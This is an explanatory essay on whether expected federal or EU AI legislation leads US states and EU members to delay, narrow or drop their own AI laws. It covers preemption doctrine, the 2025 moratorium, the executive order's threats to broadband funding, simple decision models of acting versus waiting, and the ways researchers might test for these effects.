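# Does Expected Higher-Level AI Regulation Suppress National and State Lawmaking?

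## Who may make AI law, and what counts as suppression

In the United States and the European Union, more than one government can make law on the same subject. Congress and California can both regulate artificial intelligence, as can the EU and France. A higher-level government, such as Congress or the EU, is one whose law can displace that of a lower-level government, such as California or France. Suppression occurs when a lower-level government holds back from making its own AI law because it expects one that the higher level is debating but has not yet passed.

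American states face this choice often, because they have legislated on AI and Congress mostly has not. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. In 2023 and 2024, Congress considered dozens of AI bills but enacted none that regulated AI in the private market (Rubenstein, *Federalism & Algorithms*, 2025). After the November 2026 midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, considered a federal standard possible but expected companies to still have to follow a patchwork of differing state laws.

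### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law preemption. The main kinds are easiest to tell apart with an invented example. Suppose a state requires every developer of a frontier model to report any serious safety incident to a state office within 72 hours. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; laws usually define it by the computing power that went into training it and by the developer's revenue.)

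Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. If a federal act bars states from imposing incident-reporting duties on AI developers, the 72-hour rule is preempted. Disputes are then about the statute's wording. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for Congress, notes that many statutes also carry savings clauses, which protect some categories of state law. A clause that saved laws of general application might preserve a state rule requiring companies in every industry to report dangerous accidents.

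Field preemption doesn't require such a sentence. Congress might regulate the licensing, testing and reporting of frontier models in such detail that a court infers it meant to leave no room for state law. The 72-hour rule would then be preempted even if the federal deadline were also 72 hours, because federal law displaces all state laws in an occupied field, including those that agree with it. Courts tend to define these fields narrowly. As Adkins and colleagues recount, the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until adequate waste disposal was available, because the state's reasons were economic. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, adds that a field rarely if ever covers all state regulation of an important new technology (Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*).

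Conflict preemption takes two forms. In the first, nobody can obey both laws. The Supreme Court illustrated this with a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. For the invented rule, the equivalent would be a federal act that forbade developers to tell anyone outside a federal agency about an incident for 30 days. In the second form, a company could obey both laws, but the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. For example, Congress might set up a voluntary, confidential reporting scheme because it believed companies would then be more candid, and a compulsory state report could defeat that purpose. The Court used this reasoning in 2000 to reject state-law claims that a Honda without a driver's airbag was negligently designed, because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint.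 It allowed a state-law claim in a later seatbelt case because giving carmakers a choice had not been an important federal aim there.

Outcomes like these are hard to forecast. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but they apply this presumption inconsistently. Rubenstein doubts that anyone can say how it would work for the most powerful AI models, which affect both residents' safety and national interests. A state legislator therefore has to guess both whether Congress will pass a law and how a court would interpret its wording.

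Express, field and conflict preemption differ in how a court finds that state law must yield. The terms floor and ceiling describe how much room the federal rule leaves states. Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 15 days. If that is a floor, states may require faster reporting, so the 72-hour rule survives and a neighbouring state's 30-day rule does not. A memo by the public-health law group ChangeLab Solutions explains that the federal Clean Water Act works this way, displacing laxer state pollution standards and permitting stricter ones. If the 15 days are a ceiling, no state may demand anything faster, and the 72-hour rule falls. *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that floors and ceilings differ fundamentally in their implications for institutions, even though they can look like opposite uses of a single federal power, one meant to reduce risk and the other to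 restrain excessive regulation.

Suppression depends heavily on whether states expect a federal law to set a floor or a ceiling. A state that plans to exceed an expected floor loses little by legislating now, while one that expects a ceiling may spend a whole session on a law that soon becomes void. A state content with the federal minimum might still save itself the work by waiting. Assessing suppression therefore requires knowing which kind of federal AI law was pending.

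A moratorium bans lower-level governments from making or enforcing laws on a subject for a set time. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, distinguishes it from ordinary preemption, which replaces a state rule with a federal one. A moratorium only pauses state authority and need not supply a federal rule. The best-known attempt was section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate removed it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Under the section, the 72-hour rule would have remained law but been unenforceable, and developers would not have had to report to a federal office either.

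Congress may lack the power to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. As Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Congress can choose light regulation for everyone, as it did in 1978 when it cut back federal airline rules and forbade states to regulate fares and routes. But Bullock observes that most state aviation law survived that act, whereas the proposed moratorium would have displaced nearly all state law aimed at AI.

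### Bills, executive orders and the duty to wait

A bill has no legal effect on the states until Congress enacts it. Rubenstein writes that federal law can preempt state law, but "the absence of federal law cannot." While a bill is pending, the 72-hour rule therefore binds developers exactly as it did before.

A pending bill can still change what people expect, and the bills of 2026 would have justified quite different expectations. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would, for three years, expressly displace state rules aimed at the development of AI models but leave alone rules on how people use or sell AI products. The 72-hour rule could fall on either side, since an incident may happen in training or after release. Jung also describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that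 would displace state laws that conflict with it, and reads a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell on voluntary best practices as a route to field preemption. That last reading seems strained, because the Supreme Court has declined to infer an occupied field even from detailed binding rules alone. A further Senate draft, reported in September 2026, would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

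A president cannot displace state law by executive order either. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) explains that preemption requires Congress to act or to authorise someone else to. Congress can, for example, authorise federal agencies to preempt state law through binding regulations. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) states that President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, directed against state AI laws, "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The order tells federal officials to sue states and to look for grants they can withhold. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) judged that the order's aim was to intimidate states into backing down.

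The EU differs because a pending proposal there can sometimes create a legal duty to wait, called a standstill. During a standstill, a member state that has notified a draft law to the European Commission may not adopt it until a set period has passed. A government that waits for this reason is obeying existing law, unlike an American state that waits because it expects Congress to act.

### Suppression and its look-alikes

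Suppression happens when a lower-level government delays, drops, narrows or repeals a law because of a higher-level rule that is expected but not yet in force. If the rule is already in force, the government is complying with it.

Each of the five forms could happen to the invented state's 72-hour bill. A committee could hold the bill over to the next session (delay), or the sponsor could withdraw it for good (abandonment). The legislature could pass it but limit it to incidents in which someone dies (narrowing), or pass it in full but move the starting date back a year (postponed effect). Once the law is in effect, the legislature could also repeal it.

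Cases of the later forms are easy to find, but their causes are harder to establish. Texas narrowed a broad AI bill before enacting it in June 2025. Colorado delayed its AI Act, which covers AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and the like, until June 30, 2026, but Fu and Phillips-Robins report that the governor who signed it had his own misgivings about its breadth. In 2026 Colorado lawmakers advanced a bill to replace the Act with a narrower law. By then, Jung writes, X.AI had sued, the Justice Department had joined the case and a court had blocked enforcement. That pressure came from a lawsuit under existing law and could work even if nobody expected a new federal statute.

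Four causes in particular produce the same visible result.

One cause is the expectation of displacement: legislators think Congress will soon override their law, so they do not spend time and political capital on it. When they leave the matter to the higher level because they expect it to act, their choice is called deference. Expected displacement is the only cause that fully fits the definition of suppression, and it should fade when the federal bill fails.

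A legislator who fears a penalty will hold back even if Congress looks certain to do nothing. The executive order threatens states that keep disfavoured AI laws with the loss of money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. The threat can have this effect even if no penalty is imposed. A Missouri bill on liability for AI harms met resistance over a possible loss of $900 million, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* (2026), although Jung found in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had still not published the notice that would make any state ineligible.

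Party loyalty can suppress state lawmaking even without a federal bill or grant. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah separately from the preemption attempts and the executive order. A Republican legislator may drop a bill because a Republican president asks, and would presumably be less likely to do so for a Democratic president.

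Many state AI bills would fail even without the prospect of federal regulation, and Bullock expects most never to become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from advanced models, in 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's in early 2025. Both vetoes came before the House passed its moratorium in May 2025, so they can be explained without a pending federal ban. Many observers would have seen a similar veto a year later as giving way to the federal government.

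These causes can influence the same legislator at once, and the second and third tend to affect the same states. Bullock cites the argument that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to go without it. Republican states therefore have more to lose and more reason to please the White House.

### What would count as evidence

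Whether an expected law suppressed a state law depends on what would have happened without that expectation, so the total number of laws passed is weak evidence. Because interest in AI was growing, states might have passed more AI laws than the year before but still fewer than they would have if no federal bill had been expected. A fall in the total could also have a cause other than suppression, such as an unusual number of weak bills.

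Comparing different kinds of bills is a better test. If lawmakers expect Congress to displace rules on model development but not rules on use, development bills should do worse than use bills in the same state and session. However, a federal threat can produce the same pattern if it targets the same bills. MultiState reports that the White House fought California-style safety requirements for frontier models but let bills on child protection in companion chatbots proceed. Comparing states that depend heavily on federal grants with states that do not, within each party, would help separate the effect of threats from that of an expected law. The useful cases are Democratic states that depend heavily on grants and Republican states that do not, both of which are less common.

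Timing is a further check. If lawmakers retreat because they expect a federal ban, retreats should cluster when a ban looks likely and ease after it fails, so some bills should have returned after the Senate rejected a ban in July 2025. This test is imprecise because many state legislatures sit only in the first half of the year and could not respond in July. By November, House Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach a ban to, so the expectation never fully went away.

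The reasons lawmakers give are the most direct evidence of their motives, but also the easiest to fake. A sponsor who lacks the votes may blame Congress, and a legislator worried about losing broadband money may claim to be waiting for a national standard. A stated reason deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests or matches what the legislature did. For example, a sponsor who says the state should wait for Congress is easier to believe if they revive the bill after Congress fails to act than if they never mention it again.

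There are three possible answers to test against that standard. Lower-level governments may wait, as the suppression claim predicts. They may hurry. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that a state expecting federal action might legislate first to prove that an approach works, or to strengthen its position when it bargains over exemptions. Or they may switch to regulating something that the expected law would leave to them. The invented state could shelve its 72-hour rule, pass it before Congress votes, or rewrite it as a duty on every company to report dangerous accidents, with no mention of AI.

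## The view that lower governments wait

The main argument for waiting is that a legislature must put resources into a law before it does any good, and a later federal law can void it. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a law as an investment. The legislature commits resources now for uncertain benefits in later years, can't recover them if the law fails, and can usually choose to act later instead. On this view, a state that expects Congress to legislate on AI should hesitate, just as a company would hesitate to build a factory it might lose to a change in the rules.

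### Reasons to wait

Drafting a law is only part of the burden of regulating. Adler (2007), in *When Is Two a Crowd?*, also counts the work of setting up a programme, writing regulations, defending them in court and checking that companies comply, as well as the other goals legislators give up by using political capital on this one. Adler was writing about federal environmental rules already in force, but a state takes on the same burden when a federal rule is only expected. Colorado's AI Act shows how a state can lose everything it put into a law. According to Jung, a court blocked enforcement in April 2026, more than two months before the Act was due to take effect. A new federal statute could also have blocked it.

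Legislators are also short of time. In *Top-Down Federalism*, a study of American smoking laws, McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) suggest that activity in Congress can be a relief to state legislators, because a federal solution may be coming and they can turn to other business. They therefore predict that states pass fewer laws on a subject while Congress is discussing it, and call this the intergovernmental deference hypothesis.

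A state that waits can also use what others have learned. From congressional hearings, it may learn without spending anything that a proposal is unpopular or has bad side effects. Adler adds that state lawmakers often presume that federal agencies have more technical expertise, so following a federal standard saves them the expense of developing their own. The saving might be large for frontier models, which few state offices could test themselves.

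Economists call this free-riding, and it can also happen between states. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that can each pay to try out a policy and can copy each other's successes. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and has an even chance of producing a gain of 1. A district on its own would run the trial, because it expects to gain 0.5. If an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps the district only when the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds, which happens one time in four. Its expected gain is then 0.25, which is less than the cost, so it waits. The two districts together would have gained an expected 0.5 from the second trial, since both could use the result.

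Governments do not always behave this way. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries tend to increase their action on climate change together, whereas simple free-riding would lead some to do less as others did more. Melnick attributes this to the information each country's efforts give the others about whether a green transition is worthwhile. Callander and Harstad themselves show that the prospect of a central government imposing one policy on everyone can increase experimentation, because each district wants its own policy to be chosen.

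Even a federal floor, which allows states to go further, can remove the reason for a state law. Suppose a reporting law would bring a state's residents benefits worth 8 and cost 5. If a federal floor already provides 5 of the 8, the state law adds only 3, which is less than its cost, so the state won't pass it. Residents then have less protection than if the federal government had done nothing. Adler calls this crowding out. It affects states that want somewhat more than the federal minimum, while a state that wants much more will still find its own law worthwhile.

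Waiting also helps legislators avoid blame. McCann and colleagues note that federal action can spare a state from entering a "thorny" policy area. A legislator who says that AI is a matter for Congress does not have to choose between a large employer and worried parents. After a serious accident, though, voters may ask why the state had no rule.

Companies also argue that legislators should wait because a single national rule is coming and a state law would only add to the patchwork. Technology leaders backed the 2025 moratorium on these grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar case in March 2026, saying that developers needed certainty and that "it's something only congress can provide" (Michigan Public's *Trump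 wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)). The argument has some merit, because a company that builds a reporting system for one state and then rebuilds it to meet a federal rule pays twice. But a company that wants no rule at all has just as much reason to say that a national one is coming soon.

### A model of acting or waiting

The weight these reasons deserve depends on how likely displacement is and how soon it would come. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

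Suppose a law brings a state a net benefit of b for each year it is in force and has a one-time cost of c when the state passes it. After τ years, Congress decides whether to displace state law on the subject, and does so with probability p. If it doesn't, the state can keep its law, or pass it if it hasn't yet, and the law's benefits from then on are worth V, which is more than c.

A state that acts now pays c, collects b for τ years and keeps the later benefits only if Congress leaves the law alone. Its expected gain is

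bτ − c + (1 − p)V.

A state that waits pays for the law only if Congress leaves it free to legislate. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)(V − c).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves bτ − pc, so acting now is better when

bτ > pc.

The left side is the benefit the law brings before Congress decides. The right side is the expected waste, because with probability p Congress displaces a law on which the state has already spent c. The later benefits, V, do not appear because a state that waits receives them too. A law can therefore be very valuable in the long run and still be worth postponing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 paper, makes the same point about companies. It shows that a company shouldn't invest in a project it can't undo just because the benefits exceed the costs, and that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

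With b = 2 and c = 5, the results are as follows.

| Years until Congress decides (τ) | Benefit before the decision (bτ) | Waiting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6 | Never |

Waiting is rational only when displacement is both likely and soon. If Congress will decide in a year, the state does better to wait if the chance of displacement is above 0.4. If the decision is three years away, the law produces benefits of 6 before then, which is more than its cost, so the state should act even if Congress is certain to displace the law. The turning point is 2.5 years, when the law's benefits equal its cost.

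Research on business investment supports the point about nearness. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a company that knows a tax change is coming but not what the new rate will be. The company stops investing for a time before the change, though not immediately if the change is far off. The same happens when the date is random, provided the change is likely enough to come soon. Once the new rate is known, the company carries out its postponed projects in a burst. If states behave similarly, a burst of state laws should follow the clear defeat of a federal bill. However, the company can safely wait because nobody else can take its projects, whereas a state that waits may find that a bill's sponsor has lost an election or the public has lost interest.

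A federal deadline can make displacement seem near. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Trump administration called on Congress to turn its AI framework into law by the end of 2026. A state legislator who took that deadline as the likely timing in late March would have set τ at about nine months and, with the numbers above, would have waited if they put the chance of displacement above 0.3. By June, Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI, though lawmakers had stepped back from some broader attempts (Fortune, 2026). The model predicts more state activity when displacement looks later and less likely, but states that had never intended to wait would have legislated too.

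### Adding a penalty

Now suppose federal officials threaten to punish any state that has an AI law before Congress decides. If the punishment would cost the state f and has a probability of q, acting early carries an expected penalty of qf. The state now acts only when

bτ − qf > pc.

Suppose b = 2, τ = 2, c = 5 and p = 0.3. Without a penalty, the law yields a benefit of 4 before the decision and the expected waste is 1.5, so the state acts. An expected penalty of 3 reduces the early benefit to 1, which is less than the expected waste, so the state waits even though displacement is no more likely. An expected penalty above 4 would make the state wait even if Congress were certain to do nothing.

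MultiState reports that the threat to broadband funding influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. Even a threat that isn't very credible can have this effect. A state with a 1% chance of losing $900 million, the sum raised in the Missouri debate, faces an expected loss of $9 million.

### How well the assumptions hold

Some of the model's simplifications make little difference. It values a benefit next year the same as one today. Discounting future costs and benefits by 5% a year makes waiting slightly more attractive, lowering the one-year threshold from 0.4 to about 0.36. The model also omits any protection the federal law would provide, but residents would receive that whether or not their state had acted first.

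Delays before laws take effect matter more. American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, an industry group's case for a moratorium, notes that many state AI laws take effect some time after they pass. Suppose every law takes effect a year after it passes, whether the state acts now or waits. If Congress will decide in two years, a law passed now has only one year to do any good before then, and the threshold for waiting falls from 0.8 to about 0.57.

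Assuming a single decision date is less realistic, since the push for a federal ban outlasted its defeat in the Senate. Suppose instead that Congress has a 50% chance of displacing state law at the end of every year. A state that waits one year will face the same choice the next year and wait again. If the 50% estimate is right, waiting is sensible, because a new law would last two years on average and bring benefits of 4 for a cost of 5. If the true chance is 10%, the law would last ten years on average and bring benefits of 20. A legislator should therefore lower the estimate each time Congress fails to act, because one who gives every new federal bill a 50% chance could wait for many years by mistake.

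The model also treats a state as one decision-maker, whereas a bill usually needs a sponsor, committees, two chambers and a governor, all with different incentives. A sponsor who is running for office gets publicity from passing a bill even if Congress displaces it a year later, so they have less reason to wait than the state's residents do. Parisi and colleagues account for this by extending their model to include politicians' preferences about timing. On the other hand, if someone who can block a bill, such as the governor, is alone in fearing the loss of a federal grant, the whole state can appear to be waiting.

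### Learning by waiting

The model assumes that the state knows in advance how much good its law will do, but legislators considering AI laws often don't. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) complained in March that lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced over 800 AI bills that session without much chance to study the costs and benefits. If better evidence is coming, waiting has value even when no federal law is pending.

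To include this in the model, let w be the chance that, by the time Congress decides, new evidence shows the law isn't worth having. A state that had acted early would then repeal the law and would have wasted c, just as if Congress had displaced it. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the law a waste is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − w). Suppose Congress will decide in a year, and the law costs 5 and brings 2 a year on average. If either risk is 0.3 and the other is zero, the expected waste is 1.5 and the state acts. If both are 0.3, the chance of waste is 0.51 and the expected waste is 2.55, so the state waits.

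Fagan and Khan write in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* that the published version of Parisi and colleagues' model favours delay to the extent that the costs of lawmaking are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value is growing and its short-term benefits are small. AI laws clearly meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful because new models keep raising new questions. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) show in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* that waiting is worth more when a law is more precise. For example, the invented 72-hour rule, with its detailed list of reportable incidents, would go out of date sooner than a duty to report serious incidents promptly. A state could therefore write a less precise law instead of waiting.

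While a state waits for evidence, its residents go without protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies the related problem of when to schedule a period of safety research during AI development. Later research may be more productive and stay relevant for longer, but delay is worthwhile only if the extra protection later outweighs both the protection lost in the meantime and any added danger during the research period. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information, because a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure could spread quickly to other systems. In the model, such risks raise b. A law that removed a 10% yearly chance of an accident with a loss of 20 would be worth 2 a year, even though it would appear to do nothing in most years.

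A state that waits also learns nothing unless evidence arrives without its help. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning about a technology by waiting, which delays its benefits, from learning by expanding its use, which may be impossible to reverse if the technology proves dangerous. Laws can also generate information. The invented state might want to know how often serious AI incidents happen before it requires developers to report them, but without a reporting rule somewhere, much of that information may stay inside the companies. If every state waits for another to go first, they could all know no more when Congress decides than they did at the start.

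## The view that lower governments act sooner or differently

A pending federal law can also give state legislators reasons to hurry. The debate in Congress draws attention to the subject, and states that already have a law when Congress decides may get better treatment. If so, states would pass more AI laws while a federal bill is pending. A rival view is that the number will change little, because legislators will move to subjects they expect Congress to leave to the states.

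### How a federal debate can prompt state laws

The attention effect is a rise in lawmaking at lower levels of government caused by debate at a higher level. Baumgartner, Gray and Lowery (2007), in *Federal Policy Activity and the Mobilization of State Lobbying Organizations*, trace it to ambitious politicians and lobbyists. State legislators want issues that will win votes, and they can find them quickly by watching what other politicians are talking about. Groups that dislike a federal proposal may seek protection in the states, and groups that like it may decide their own state is ready for something similar.

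State legislators can also copy text from federal bills, such as a definition or a reporting duty, even if Congress never votes on those bills. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

States defer only if they believe Congress will act, but a congressional debate can attract attention even when it is unlikely to produce a law. The attention effect should therefore be easiest to see when Congress argues a great deal and passes nothing, as in September 2026. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI before the midterms, except perhaps for a weak measure on consumers' electricity costs.

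A burst of state laws after Congress fails to act is harder to interpret. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner 2008) reports that when Congress failed to act on immigration in 2007, state legislators introduced 1,562 immigration bills and passed 240 of them, both double the 2006 level. The federal debate may have drawn attention to immigration, but the view that states wait for Congress also predicts a burst once Congress has failed. Laws passed while a federal bill still has a chance are better evidence of an attention effect.

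Baumgartner and colleagues compared congressional hearings in 12 policy areas, such as health and banking, with the number of bills in the 50 state legislatures in 1999. Areas with more hearings in 1998 had more state bills in 1999. Once they accounted for the 1998 hearings, areas with more hearings in 1999 had fewer state bills that year. States may therefore hold back while Congress is considering a subject and take it up a year later. The two effects are very hard to separate, however, because areas with many hearings in one year nearly always had many in the other (the correlation was 0.95). Baumgartner and colleagues also left out preemption because they considered it infrequent, so their results offer little evidence about how states act when they expect federal law to override their own.

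The same study found that the effect on lobbying depended on the subject. In areas that the federal government funded or regulated alongside the states, such as education, its model predicted about 46 registered organisations per interest category in a state after a year with many hearings, and 15 after a year with few. In other areas, it predicted 17 after many hearings and 47 after few. AI probably belongs with the other areas, since Washington doesn't run a joint programme of AI regulation with the states. That weakens the case for expecting an attention effect. However, legislatures with high pay, large staffs and long sessions responded more strongly to hearings, and California's ranked first on that measure. The antismoking study by McCann and colleagues is a closer test because it covers the laws states adopted.

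### What a state can gain by going first

An existing state law gives people something to defend when Congress negotiates. In 2017, Senate Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, under which many states had expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nevada's expansion had given about 200,000 residents insurance. Karch and Rose, in *Responsive States*, recount that Nevada's Republican senator, Dean Heller, told colleagues they had "to protect Medicaid expansion states" and would need the approval of the Republican governors who had expanded the programme. The repeal failed, partly because governors opposed it. A state AI law would usually give people less to defend, since few residents would notice its loss as quickly as the loss of their health insurance.

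An early state law may also become the model for a federal one. Lowery and colleagues cite research showing that the federal government later adopted nearly 60% of the welfare experiments that states ran between 1978 and 1996. But many of these experiments were part of a joint federal programme, so federal officials had more reason to follow them than they would a state's AI law.

States can also use their laws to gain bargaining power. Dinan's *How States Talk Back to Washington and Strengthen American Federalism* describes states that pass measures at odds with federal law in the hope that officials won't enforce the federal law or that the Supreme Court will limit it. They have had some success on subjects such as marijuana and abortion. With AI, a strict state law might persuade companies to accept a federal rule they would otherwise have opposed.

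The model of acting or waiting can include these advantages. Let g be the expected value of everything a state receives only if it legislates before Congress decides. Acting now is then better when

bτ + g − qf > pc.

As before, bτ is the benefit the law brings before Congress decides, qf is the expected penalty and pc is the expected waste if Congress displaces the law.

Suppose a state law brings a benefit of 2 a year and costs 5, and nobody is threatening a penalty. Congress will decide in one year whether to displace the law, and the chance that it will is 0.6. If acting early brings no extra gain, the state waits, because the year's benefit of 2 is less than the expected waste of 3 (0.6 × 5).

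Now suppose that if Congress does displace state law, there is a 30% chance that it will exempt laws already in force. If the later benefits of a surviving law are worth 20, the early-mover gain is

g = 0.6 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.6.

The left side rises to 5.6, which is more than 3, so the state acts. It would wait again only if the expected penalty were more than 2.6.

In this example, a higher chance of displacement gives the state more reason to legislate now. If that chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected waste grows from 3 to 4.5, but the early-mover gain grows from 3.6 to 5.4, so the advantage of acting now increases from 2.6 to 2.9. This happens whenever the later benefits multiplied by the chance of an exemption (6 here) exceed the cost of the law (5 here).

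The cut-off date for an exemption matters for the same reason. States have a reason to rush if Congress exempts every law in force when the federal act passes, but not if it exempts only laws that predate the federal bill, because a new state law would not qualify. The moratorium proposed in 2025 gave states no general reason to rush, because it would have stopped them from enforcing old laws as well as new ones. A state that rushed in response would have needed another motive, such as influencing the negotiations.

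### The same number of laws on different subjects

Federal proposals rarely threaten all kinds of state AI law equally. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, for example, would spare state rules on how people use AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Legislators can see from these proposals and promises which bills are likely to survive.

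Suppose a state has time for one AI bill this year. It could require developers to report incidents, with benefits of 2.5 a year, or restrict how chatbots talk to children, with benefits of 2 a year. Each law would cost 5, and Congress will decide in a year. If the reporting law has a 0.6 chance of being displaced, its expected waste is 3, which exceeds the 2.5 gained by acting a year earlier, so the state does better to postpone it. If the chatbot law has only a 0.1 chance of being displaced, its expected waste is 0.5, and the state can pass it now. The state therefore passes the chatbot law, even though it does less good each year, because Congress is less likely to displace it.

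Exemptions also weaken political objections to a state bill. A company can't easily argue that Congress is about to void a state child-safety law if the federal draft exempts such laws. A Republican state legislator can vote for the child-safety bill without defying a Republican president.

A count of laws would miss a shift in what those laws cover. A state might pass ten AI laws in each of two years, while the number that regulate model development falls from four to one. If legislators dropped the development bills because they expected a federal law, that expectation suppressed state lawmaking on development, even though they passed other AI laws instead.

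A change in subject doesn't prove that exemptions caused it, though. ABC News reported that the narrower bills of 2026 came after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. Those governors had objected to the burden on the industry, which they could have done without any federal bill. Restrictions on children's chatbots are also likely to be popular regardless of any exemption. To show that exemptions influenced lawmakers, a researcher would need to find that bills on the exempt subjects became more common after the exemptions were known, and by more than their earlier growth would predict.

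The researcher would also have to read the bills, not just their titles. A legislator could take a duty on developers to test their models before release, limit it to chatbots that children use, and call the result a child-protection bill. Sorting by title would then suggest that the state had moved away from regulating development, when it had kept part of the original duty under a safer name.

### Laws passed because Washington objects

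Some legislators act because the other party controls the national government. When a Republican president barred federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, Democratic officials in eight states passed laws to encourage and fund it. The next Democratic president brought federal policy into line with those laws (Bulman-Pozen, *Partisan Federalism*, 2014). After the Federal Communications Commission moved in 2017 to repeal rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally, legislators in about thirty states introduced proposals to get around the repeal, according to Karch and Rose.

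A legislator can win votes by defying a president even if the resulting law doesn't influence Congress and soon becomes void, so this motive differs from early-mover gains. It also differs from the attention effect, in which a federal debate makes an issue more prominent for legislators of either party.

Miras and Rouse (2021), in *Partisan Misalignment and the Counter-Partisan Response*, tested whether states respond in this way. They compared liberal and conservative shifts in American states' policies between 1974 and 2019 with the party in control of each state and the other party's power in Washington. Both parties' states moved further in their preferred direction when the opposing party had more control nationally. The effect was modest for Republican states and much larger for Democratic ones, and it appeared only from the mid-1990s, as politics became more polarised.

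The study covers state policy as a whole, so it doesn't show how states respond to a particular federal bill. It also can't easily separate defiance from a practical wish to fill a gap. A Democratic state might pass an AI law because opposing a Republican president is popular, or because its legislators think a Republican Congress won't provide the protection they want.

For AI, the results suggest that Democratic states would be especially active under President Trump. But party opposition can't explain all the activity in 2026. Republicans also introduced AI bills, and ABC News reported that an Illinois bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models passed the legislature almost unanimously.

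Partisan opposition can also hide the effect of a threat. A threat to withhold broadband money may deter a Republican legislator but give a Democratic one a popular reason to go ahead. If the two responses are about equally strong, the national total will barely change, and an analyst who looks only at that total may conclude that the threat had no effect. Comparing states by party would show both responses. A change of president would be another test, because responses caused by partisan opposition should then switch parties, while the attention effect should not.

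### Which way the influence runs

All of these arguments assume that federal proposals change what states do, but state laws may prompt the federal proposals. A company that faces different rules in several states has good reason to ask Congress for a single one. Carmakers turned to federal law in the 1960s after states began to regulate exhaust emissions. If AI companies are doing the same, federal preemption bills will appear when states are legislating most, even if the bills have no effect on the states.

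A correlation between state lawmaking and federal proposals could easily mislead. Suppose states pass many AI laws, companies persuade members of Congress to propose a ban, and the proposal then discourages some further state laws. State activity and federal proposals would still be high at about the same time, so the proposal might appear to have encouraged state laws when it had suppressed some. A separate event, such as a widely reported AI accident, could also lead both levels of government to act at once without either influencing the other.

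Lowery and colleagues tested whether state bills lead to congressional hearings. Using the same 12 policy areas, they compared yearly changes in the number of hearings in the late 1990s with changes in the number of state bills in the same year and the year before. If states set Congress's agenda, more bills on a subject should have led to more hearings a year later. They found no significant effect in either comparison.

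This is only weak evidence against reverse causation for AI. Lowery and colleagues had between 36 and 48 observations, too few to rule out a moderate effect. They also counted hearings on any aspect of a subject, whereas the worry about AI is that state laws lead to bills that would override them. Companies can seek an override without a hearing, for example through a clause in a budget bill, and they may take more than a year to get it.

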